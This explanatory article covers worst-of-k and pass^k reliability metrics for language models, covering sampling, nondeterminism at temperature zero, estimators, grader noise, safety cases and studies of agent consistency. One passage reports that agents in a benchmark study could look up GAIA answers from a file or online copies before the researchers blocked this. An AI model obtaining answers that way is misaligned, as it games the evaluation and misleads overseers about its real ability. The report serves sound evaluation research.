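# Worst-of-k reliability: what variation between samples means for the safety of deployed reasoning models

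## Why one question gets different answers, and what a safety case must show

Worst-of-k reliability scores a language model by the worst of k answers to the same question, whereas most tests score a single answer or the average of several. The measure is useful because a language model seldom gives exactly the same answer twice. Usually only the wording differs, but occasionally the advice does too, and a tester who sees only a good answer will miss a bad one that a user later receives.

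Suppose a man on the blood thinner warfarin asks an AI medical assistant which painkiller he can use for a sore back. A good answer warns him against ibuprofen, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A tester asks the assistant this exact question twenty times. Nineteen answers contain the warning, but the twentieth suggests ibuprofen with food and does not mention bleeding.

That example is made up, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a real one in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*. They gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital, three times each. One patient was a 76-year-old man with slurred speech and weakness on one side, who seemed to be having a stroke. His blood pressure differed between his arms, which pointed to a tear in the wall of the aorta. The anti-clotting drugs that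 doctors give for strokes can be fatal to a patient with such a tear. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each reasoned correctly in two of their three runs, but in the other run each dropped the tear from the possible diagnoses and recommended anti-clotting drugs. These two models had the highest average scores and the fewest dangerous answers of the six.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. One complete answer or attempt at a task is called a *sample* or *run*.

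Temperature is the number that sets how random the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, then its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ one token has probability 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities become roughly 0.99 and 0.01, and at $T = 2$ they become 0.75 and 0.25. As $T$ approaches zero, the more probable token's probability approaches 1, so software implements a temperature of zero by picking the most probable token every time, which is usually called greedy decoding.

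Most sampled tokens don't affect the substance of an answer, but a few change everything that follows. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for these few by going back through finished answers from GPT-3.5, swapping in other likely tokens at each position, and letting the model complete the text many times from there. For example, when asked about the British head of state, an answer that begins by stating that the current year is 2021 ends with Queen Elizabeth, and one that begins with 2024 ends with King Charles. On one trivia question, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the probability suddenly concentrated on a wrong one. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were, unexpectedly, punctuation marks.

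GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its answers were short. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. A longer chain has more points where the reasoning can diverge, but also more chances to correct mistakes. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows a single 67,117-character chain that the model OLMo-3.1-32B-Think wrote for a geometry problem. The researchers restarted the model 16 times from each of many points in the chain and counted how often it reached the right answer. In the first quarter, where the model set up an area calculation, made a mistake and fixed it, the share of correct answers moved between 0.62 and 1.00. Later it settled at 1.00, and the remaining uncertainty about the next token was only between interchangeable wordings. The researchers chose this chain as an illustration,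 and 16 restarts would often miss a rare failure. Still, the result fits with *Thought Anchors* (2025), which found that some sentences in a reasoning chain have an outsized influence on the final answer. That work did not formally examine how models correct their own errors, so it does not settle whether longer chains make the final answer more or less stable.

The aorta case may have happened this way, with an early sentence treating the patient as a stroke patient and everything after it forming a competent plan for treating a stroke. But Liu and colleagues could not see the models' internal reasoning.

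### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Setting the temperature to 0 stops random sampling, but in practice it does not guarantee the same output every time. The belief that it does is common. According to Cohere's documentation page *Temperature*, a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

The best-known demonstration is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

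Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different token scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one scores higher.

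To explain why the order of addition changes between requests, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the scheduling of the many threads that a graphics chip runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees. Its engineers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got bit-for-bit identical results. They attribute the variation to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though none of their text leaks into it. When the lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, a test workload that had taken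 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving software SGLang that builds on this work.

The difference between "Queens" and "New York City" is harmless, but the same tiny errors can have larger effects in a long chain of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of chips and in batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with under 2 points for a comparable model without reasoning. In one example, the words "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but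 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which put "have" first. Running the same calculations at 32-bit precision removed nearly all of the variation. The 9-point figure is not a reliable guide to today's large systems, because the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the competition has just 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. The larger effect in reasoning models is more interesting, and it is what the forking account would predict. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic at all, also cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

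Many reasoning models do not let users set the temperature. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, runs at a fixed temperature of 1.0 and returns an error for any other value. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a reseller of model access. DeepSeek's models also ignore it while they reason, and they give no error message, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. A hospital's software team could therefore set the temperature to zero, see no error, and believe that it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings such as temperature differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reasoning models generally accept none of these settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature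 when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

### Samples, paraphrases and prompts

Everything so far concerns repeated samples of exactly the same prompt. People often use "inconsistency" for other things too, and it helps to distinguish them because they need different tests.

One reason answers differ is sensitivity to wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores this separately from consistency across identical runs. Its example is a customer service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Such an agent could give the same result every time for each phrase, and rerunning the first phrase, however many times, would not reveal the failure on the second.

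Some questions are also harder than others. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a set of clinical questions and found that the serious errors were concentrated in a few of them. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 chose an answer that the researchers had classed as high-risk. Agreement between models is not quite the same as agreement between samples of one model, but a second try probably wouldn't help much on that question.

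Finally, the model itself can change. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* points out that developers release new versions, sometimes without users being able to see what changed, and that the same prompt may then get different results. A tester who runs a prompt ten times in March and ten times in June may be testing two different versions of the model.

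### Failure probability

The *failure probability*, $p$, is the chance that one sample from a given prompt fails a stated criterion. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) defines $p$ for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and treats each answer as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. The natural estimate of $p$ is the number of failures divided by the number of samples, which for the warfarin question is 1/20, or 0.05. With only twenty samples this estimate is rough, since an assistant whose true $p$ is 0.05 would get through twenty runs without a failure about 36% of the time.

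Treating answers as independent is an approximation, as Broadwater acknowledges. Answers from the same server in the same hour may share some hidden influence, which would make the estimate less certain than it looks. Interpreting $p$ also requires knowing what counts as a failure. Broadwater counts gibberish as well as harmful answers. Liu and colleagues had two emergency physicians score each answer from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, next steps and treatment, and called an answer dangerous if any of the three scores was 2 or lower. Failure rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

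A *systematic failure* recurs on nearly every sample of a prompt, so $p$ is close to 1. An *intermittent failure* appears on only some samples. Suppose two assistants take a test of 100 questions. The first always fails the same five questions and never fails the rest, while the second has a $p$ of 0.05 on every question. Both average 95%, and if the tester runs each question once, both will show about five failures. As Rabanser and colleagues observe, accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. If the tester repeats the test, the first assistant fails the same five questions, while the second fails a different handful. The first assistant's developer can therefore find the questions it fails and send them to a human, which the second's developer cannot do. But a patient who doubts the second assistant's answer can ask again and will probably get a better one, whereas asking the first assistant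 again does not help.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, most failures were intermittent. Of 324 pairings of a case with a model, 34 produced at least one dangerous answer in three runs. Of these, 31 did so in one or two runs, and only three did so in all of them. But three runs are too few to classify a pairing reliably. A pairing with a $p$ of 0.05 would produce no dangerous answers in three runs about 86% of the time, so some of the 290 pairings that looked safe probably were not. An intermittent failure can also look systematic, since a pairing with a $p$ of 0.7 would produce dangerous answers in all three runs about a third of the time.

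### What a safety case is

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The idea comes from safety-critical engineering, which deals with systems whose failure can kill people or do serious damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries later adopted it, including car manufacturing and healthcare, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

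For the medical assistant, the claim might be that it will not put patients at unacceptable risk when they ask about medicines. The claim applies only in one setting, a pharmacy's website for adults with a pharmacist on call. The evidence might be the results of 500 questions with twenty runs each. The argument connects this evidence to the claim by showing that the test questions resemble what patients ask, that the graders notice a missing warning, that the pharmacy runs the same model with the same settings as the testers did, and that twenty runs are enough. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence without an argument in between.

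Feakins and colleagues also make a broader criticism of how AI developers write safety cases. In older industries, a safety case is developed alongside the system, from the first design until it goes out of service. AI developers tend to write theirs at the end, and in effect argue that a model is safe to release because their tests found nothing wrong. Nobody accepts an aircraft engine on that basis. Its safety rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues consider the objection that AI is too new for this comparison, but think the older lessons still hold. If they are right, repeated runs can only be part of the evidence, however many there are.

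An average score is a poor basis for a safety case, because each user receives a single sampled answer and a large deployment produces millions of them. Runs with similar averages can also differ on individual items. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs of a model over 408 classifications had similar overall scores, yet any two of them disagreed on between 14 and 20 items. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still average well. Aviation regulators state their target as a rate over use, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In similar terms, if 10,000 patients ask the warfarin question in a year and the model answers correctly 95% of the time, about 500 of them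 will not get the warning.

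## How worst-of-k scores are defined and estimated

Nineteen good answers about warfarin and one bad one can be combined into a single score in several ways, and these can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Best of k and worst of k

The oldest of these measures, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, averaged over tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k makes sense for programming because a programmer can run every candidate through automatic tests and keep one that works, which a patient can't do with medical advice.

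*Pass^k* is the chance that all k samples succeed, again averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it to measure how reliably customer service agents behave over repeated trials. For a single task with failure probability $p$ and independent samples, the two measures are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - p^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = (1-p)^k$$

As k grows, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0, unless the model always succeeds or always fails at the task. Chen and colleagues show three of their problems, which Codex solves in a single sample with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 tries at each, Codex would almost certainly solve the two easier problems at least once and would have a 39% chance of solving the hardest. The chance of eight successes in a row is 43% on the easiest problem and less than one in a million on the middle one.

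The best settings also differ between the two measures. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. That variety is harmful when every answer has to be good, so tuning a model for pass@k may worsen its pass^k.

*Worst-of-k* is the expected lowest score among k samples of the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It also covers the many answers that are graded on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. If the only scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the lowest of k scores is 1 only when all k samples succeed, so worst-of-k equals pass^k. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, use the graded version, which they call "worst at k", on ten answers to each of 60 clinical cases.

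### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows a task's true failure probability, so testers have to estimate pass^k from runs. The simplest method is to run each task exactly k times and count the tasks that succeeded every time. It gives the right answer on average, but it is noisy, because each task contributes either 0 or 1. A better method is to do more runs than k. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

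$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The matching formula for pass@k is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which Chen and colleagues used with 200 runs per problem.

Suppose nine of ten runs succeeded and k is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs from the ten, 126 leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 0.50. The same answer follows without counting, because choosing five runs splits the ten into two halves and the failed run is equally likely to be in either.

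Raising the observed success rate to the kth power overstates worst-of-k whenever a task has both successes and failures and k is more than 1. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, this shortcut gives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It treats the five runs as drawn *with replacement*, so the same run can be drawn more than once. Five such draws include only about 4.1 different runs on average, which makes them more likely to miss the failed run. The same shortcut understates pass@k, and Chen and colleagues warn against it.

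The careful formula is correct on average, although the shortcut can be closer to the true value in a particular test. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.9, which makes its true pass^5 0.59. If many testers each run the model ten times, about 35% of them will see ten successes, 39% will see nine, 19% will see eight, and the rest will see fewer. The careful formula gives these testers estimates of 1.00, 0.50, 0.22 and so on, which average 0.59, the true value. The shortcut gives them 1.00, 0.59, 0.33 and so on, which average 0.65. The shortcut is right for the testers who see nine successes, but they can't tell, because they don't know the true rate. Statisticians call the careful formula *unbiased* because its estimates average to the true value, though any single estimate can still be far off. In this example, the standard deviation of its estimates is 0.33 with ten runs and 0.49 with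 five.

The unbiased estimate for graded scores follows the same logic. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. The score in position $i$ is the lowest in a group of k if the group contains it and takes its other $k-1$ members from the $n-i$ scores above it. Weighting each score by the share of groups in which it comes lowest gives

$$\widehat{\text{worst-of-}k} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, s_{(i)}$$

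For example, suppose that five answers to one question, each scored out of 5, get 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and k is 2. There are ten possible pairs. The 2 is the lowest score in four of them, the 4 is the lowest in three, and the other three contain only 5s. The estimate is (4 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 5) / 10, or 3.5, compared with an average score of 4.2. At k = 3 the estimate drops to 2.9, and at k = 5 it is the lowest score, 2.

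The tester estimates both kinds of score separately for each task and then averages over tasks. Pooling all the runs first would discard information about which task each failure came from.

### Two models with the same average

Models A and B both average 90%, but model A succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

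| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| pass^2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass^16 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

Model A scores higher on pass@8 because it almost never fails the same task eight times in a row, but Model B scores much higher on pass^8. Model B's score is the same at every k because repeating a task never changes the outcome.

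All of model A's failures are intermittent and all of model B's are systematic. Worst-of-k penalises intermittent failures more heavily than the average does, but it counts systematic failures exactly as the average does, so running model B more than once per task reveals no further failures. This makes pass^8 a poor guide to which model is safer. If model B fails the warfarin question, every patient who asks it gets dangerous advice, yet model B's pass^8 is still more than twice model A's.

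Between these extremes, worst-of-k depends mostly on tasks the model already completes nearly every time. Raising a task's success rate from 0.3 to 0.5 leaves its pass^16 close to zero, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 increases pass^16 from 0.44 to 0.85. A developer could therefore improve a model a great deal on its hardest questions with little effect on the score.

### Measuring consistency on its own

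Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that did not depend on how often an agent succeeds. They run each task several times, compute the observed success rate $\hat p$, and score the task as

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

before averaging over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, $\hat p(1 - \hat p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when successes and failures are equally common. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. The score is therefore 0 for a task that succeeds half the time, and 1 for a task with the same result on every run. Model A's true score is 0.64 and model B's is 1.

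An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from success. If a developer improves an agent from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Success rates of 10% and 90% both score 0.64. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the success rate, and a minimum consistency score without a minimum success rate would accept an agent that always fails.

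The score is also too high when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times. Five runs cannot split evenly between successes and failures, so a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average when it should score 0. For model A's tasks, the average score from five runs would be about 0.71.

### What measured curves look like

Real models fall between A and B, and the shape of the curve as k grows shows which one they resemble.

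In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to help that customer using the company's tools and written policies. Software then checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. In 2024 GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. With a 61.2% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. So GPT-4o was far from consistent, but it completed a core of tasks nearly every time. Some of the variation may have come from the simulated customer, which can phrase things differently on each run. Unlike the warfarin test, τ-bench therefore does not repeat exactly the same input.

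GPT-4o is long out of date, and τ-bench is dated too. Later researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues use only the other 26. A Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one set of results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included questions from the test. It has since paused updates. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds telephone support tasks in which the customer can also operate the equipment. Rabanser and colleagues still find the gap between pass@k and pass^k in much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

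Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a more recent curve in *CARM*, which proposes a change to how developers train reasoning models. As a baseline, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, by ordinary reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers from it to each of 90 problems from three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. The last column of the table shows what the results would have been if the model had the same chance of success on every problem.

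| k | Baseline's worst-of-k | If every problem were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.42% | 70.42% |
| 2 | 62.70% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 55.30% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 49.04% | 6.0% |
| 16 | 44.38% | 0.4% |

The measured curve falls much more slowly than the hypothetical one, so this model is very different from model A. It also differs from model B, whose curve would be flat. The scores also give a minimum for the share of problems with intermittent failures. A problem that the model got right all 16 times adds a full point to worst-of-16, so the model can have done this on at most 44.38% of the problems. The baseline's best-of-16 score was 88.26%, so it can have been wrong all 16 times on at most 11.74%. On the remaining problems, at least about 44%, the model was right on some samples and wrong on others.

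Zhang and colleagues state that they draw their samples with replacement, which makes their worst-of-k figures too high. A problem with 15 correct answers out of 16 adds 0.36 to their worst-of-16, but it would add 0 if they sampled without replacement, because the 16 draws would include the wrong answer. They also chose the training checkpoint with the highest average on the same 90 problems, which probably raises the whole curve slightly. They caution that worst-of-k measures whether a model can repeat a result, not how well it handles unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

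Graded scores can also fall when only the worst attempt counts. In *WebCompass*, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) tested models on building, editing and repairing web pages, with an AI judge scoring the results. For two models, they made four attempts at each task and kept the lowest score. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 66.96 to 53.56, and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 39.95 to 27.78.

Lei and colleagues conclude that Gemini is more consistent as well as better, because it kept about 80% of its score while Qwen kept less than 70%. But the two models lost nearly the same number of points, 13.4 and 12.2. A model with a low average has less room to fall before it reaches zero, so it isn't obvious which comparison is fairer. Gemini's worst attempt out of four was still better on average than a typical attempt by Qwen. The judge cost $4.66 per result, so grading four attempts at all 1,526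 WebCompass tasks would cost about $28,000 per model, and few testers will use a large k at that price.

### How grading errors affect the minimum

Random grading mistakes partly cancel in an average, because some scores are too high and others too low. They tend to lower a worst-of-k score, because the lowest of k scores is more likely than the others to be one that the grader marked too harshly.

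Suppose a medical assistant never gives a bad answer, but the grader wrongly fails 2% of good ones at random. The average score is 98%, close to the true 100%. The pass^8 score is 0.98 to the eighth power, or 85%, and pass^16 is 72%. A tester who trusted these figures would think a perfect assistant had a serious consistency problem.

The same thing happens with graded scores. If every answer deserves 80 out of 100 and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of four scores will average about 75, and the lowest of ten about 72. Grading every answer equally harshly does not have this effect, because it lowers the average and the minimum by the same amount.

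Lei and colleagues compared their judge with people on 200 samples and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. This agreement is good but leaves room for some noise. As a rough check, suppose that scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. A correlation of 0.95 would then leave errors with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If these errors are independent of the other sources of variation, their variances add, and the errors would account for only about 1.6 of the 13.4 points that Gemini lost.

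Medical answers are harder to grade. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the grader and checked it against five cancer specialists on 411 pass-or-fail criteria. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for random guessing when the two verdicts are equally common. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601 against the specialists, who averaged 0.625 against each other. By this measure the grader was almost as good as a specialist, but the specialists disagreed so often that a single low score from either is weak evidence that an answer was bad.

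This problem gets worse as models get safer. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the grader wrongly fails 2% of safe answers, about 95% of the answers it fails will be safe. One sensible remedy is to have a human expert reread the lowest-scoring answer to each prompt, which is much less work than rereading them all. But this doesn't correct for dangerous answers that the grader passed, which raise the score. If a grader misses half of model A's failures, model A's pass^8 appears to be 0.66 instead of 0.43.

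If τ-bench has the wrong answer key for a task, an agent that does the right thing fails on every run. This error looks like a systematic failure and lowers the average and pass^k equally. Ambiguous instructions are more likely to cause intermittent failures, because the agent can read them differently from run to run.

Another way to reduce the effect of a single misgraded answer is to average several of the worst runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the mean of the worst 20% of runs alongside the single lowest result. With 20 runs, this averages the four lowest, so one grading error has a quarter of the effect. The minimum over all runs can fall but never rise as runs are added, so more testing tends to lower the score. The mean of the worst 20% avoids this problem, as does worst-of-k if k stays fixed while n grows. The paper also reports the share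 of runs that reach a set score, which it calls similar in spirit to pass^k. But that share is an average, and it would be 90% for both model A and model B.

### Why scores at different k are not comparable

Published results use different values of k. The τ-bench figure uses 8, WebCompass uses 4, and *CARM* uses up to 16, while *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) goes no higher than 2. There, a travel-booking agent succeeded on 87.5% of single runs and had a pass^2 of 75%. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 25% on τ-bench, which requires eight successes in a row. If the travel agent had an 87.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would be 34%. Even comparing 34% with 25% would be weak evidence of which agent is more reliable, because the tasks differ.

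Converting a score from one k to another requires knowing how failures are spread over tasks, which cannot be worked out from the average. A model with an average of 70.42%, like the *CARM* baseline, could have a worst-of-16 score anywhere between 0.4%, if all its tasks were equally hard, and 70.42%, if all its failures were systematic. If testers publish the number of successes for each task, anyone can work out pass^k for every k up to the number of runs.

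## How much reasoning models vary from run to run

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied whether AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to their paper, they ran every task five times. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, each with a single correct answer. The other was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors.

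The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main finding is that accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months while reliability improved only slightly. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, averages 16.7% accuracy over the two benchmarks and scores 0.69 for reliability. Gemini 3.5 Flash averages 80.0% and scores 0.85.

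Whether that improvement is "small" depends on how one reads the scale. Reliability does not start near zero as accuracy does, because consistent failure counts as consistency. Between these two models, the gap to a perfect score fell by about half for reliability and about three quarters for accuracy. Nearly four fifths of the reliability gain came from agents judging their own work better, which raised predictability from 0.43 to 0.81. Consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.77, and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97.

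### Outcome consistency, model by model

Outcome consistency is the part of the score that matters most for worst-of-k. It depends only on how far each task's success rate is from one half. The figures below come from Princeton University's tracker, specifically its *Provider* page for Google, its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and its pages for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on the airline tasks. The GAIA figures for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 are calculated from their averages over both benchmarks. The table omits the study's tests of GPT-5.2 at a "medium" reasoning setting.

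| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | Airline accuracy | Airline outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 20.5% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 59.0% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 71.8% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60.3% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 82.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
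| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 79.5% | 0.83 |

GPT-5.5 answers nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its consistency is almost the same. Consistency is averaged over questions, and each question can lower the average by at most its full share, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least 40% of the questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this happened on at least 16%.

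Claude 3 Haiku is as consistent on GAIA as Gemini 3.5 Flash, mainly because Haiku nearly always fails. An agent with 12.9% accuracy cannot score below 0.55 for outcome consistency, even if its successes are spread as evenly as possible, whereas an agent with 50% accuracy could score 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily from GAIA's easiest level to its hardest, rather than dipping at medium difficulty, as one might expect where success and failure are both likely. They think the models that became more consistent on hard questions did so because they failed them every time.

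The airline scores are much less precise than two decimal places suggest. They also appear to come from three runs of each task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that percentage. The accuracy and consistency figures of all seven models in the table fit three runs per task. If that is right, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash on four, GPT-5.2 on six and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 differ by a single task.

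An earlier version of the study reported lower outcome consistency, between 30% and 75% according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the preprint. Several readers then noticed that the formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with even one dissenting run, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it. The old scores therefore show the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, which means the agents in the preprint had mixed results on between 25% and 70% of tasks. The team also found that agents could sometimes look up GAIA's answers, either in a file in their working directory or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked these routes before producing the final results.

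The agents also varied in how they reached a result. Rabanser and colleagues compared the actions in different runs of a task, scoring their mix and their order separately. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for the mix but 0.61 for the order. The agents chose similar steps each time but took them in a different order, which makes a failure harder to trace even when most runs end well.

### Larger models, reasoning models and the temperature setting

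Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the table, each of Google's Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line, matches or beats the nearest Pro model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more in which one they use. The evidence for this is weak. Some small models are consistent only because they fail so often, and on the airline tasks the Flash and Pro models in each pair differ by about two tasks. The fairest comparison is probably between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy is close on both benchmarks. It gives no sign that the larger model is more consistent, but the two are also from different generations.

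Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning, though their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. On the airline tasks they were not significantly more consistent.

However, the two groups ran under different conditions. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that any variation would come from sources such as rounding and batching. The reasoning models do not accept that setting, so they ran at their defaults, with random sampling switched on, as the paper mentions in a footnote. The reasoning models therefore had an extra source of variation, and a tie on the airline tasks may hide a real advantage for them. The same problem affects the trend over time, because the older models mostly lack reasoning and the newer ones mostly have it. Some of the apparent lack of progress in consistency could come from comparing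 old models at temperature zero with new ones at their defaults.

The default settings are the ones that matter for deciding whether to deploy one of these systems, since customers will get answers produced with them. The study is good evidence that recent reasoning models, as people use them, still give mixed results from run to run on many tasks, but weaker evidence about whether reasoning makes a model more or less consistent.

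Intermittent failures would matter less if agents could detect them. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues prompted the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then calculated how often a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would give 0.5. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.52 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.41. Recent models estimate their overall success rates better, but a company that sent Gemini 3.5 Flash's least confident cases to a human would catch hardly more failures than by picking cases at random.

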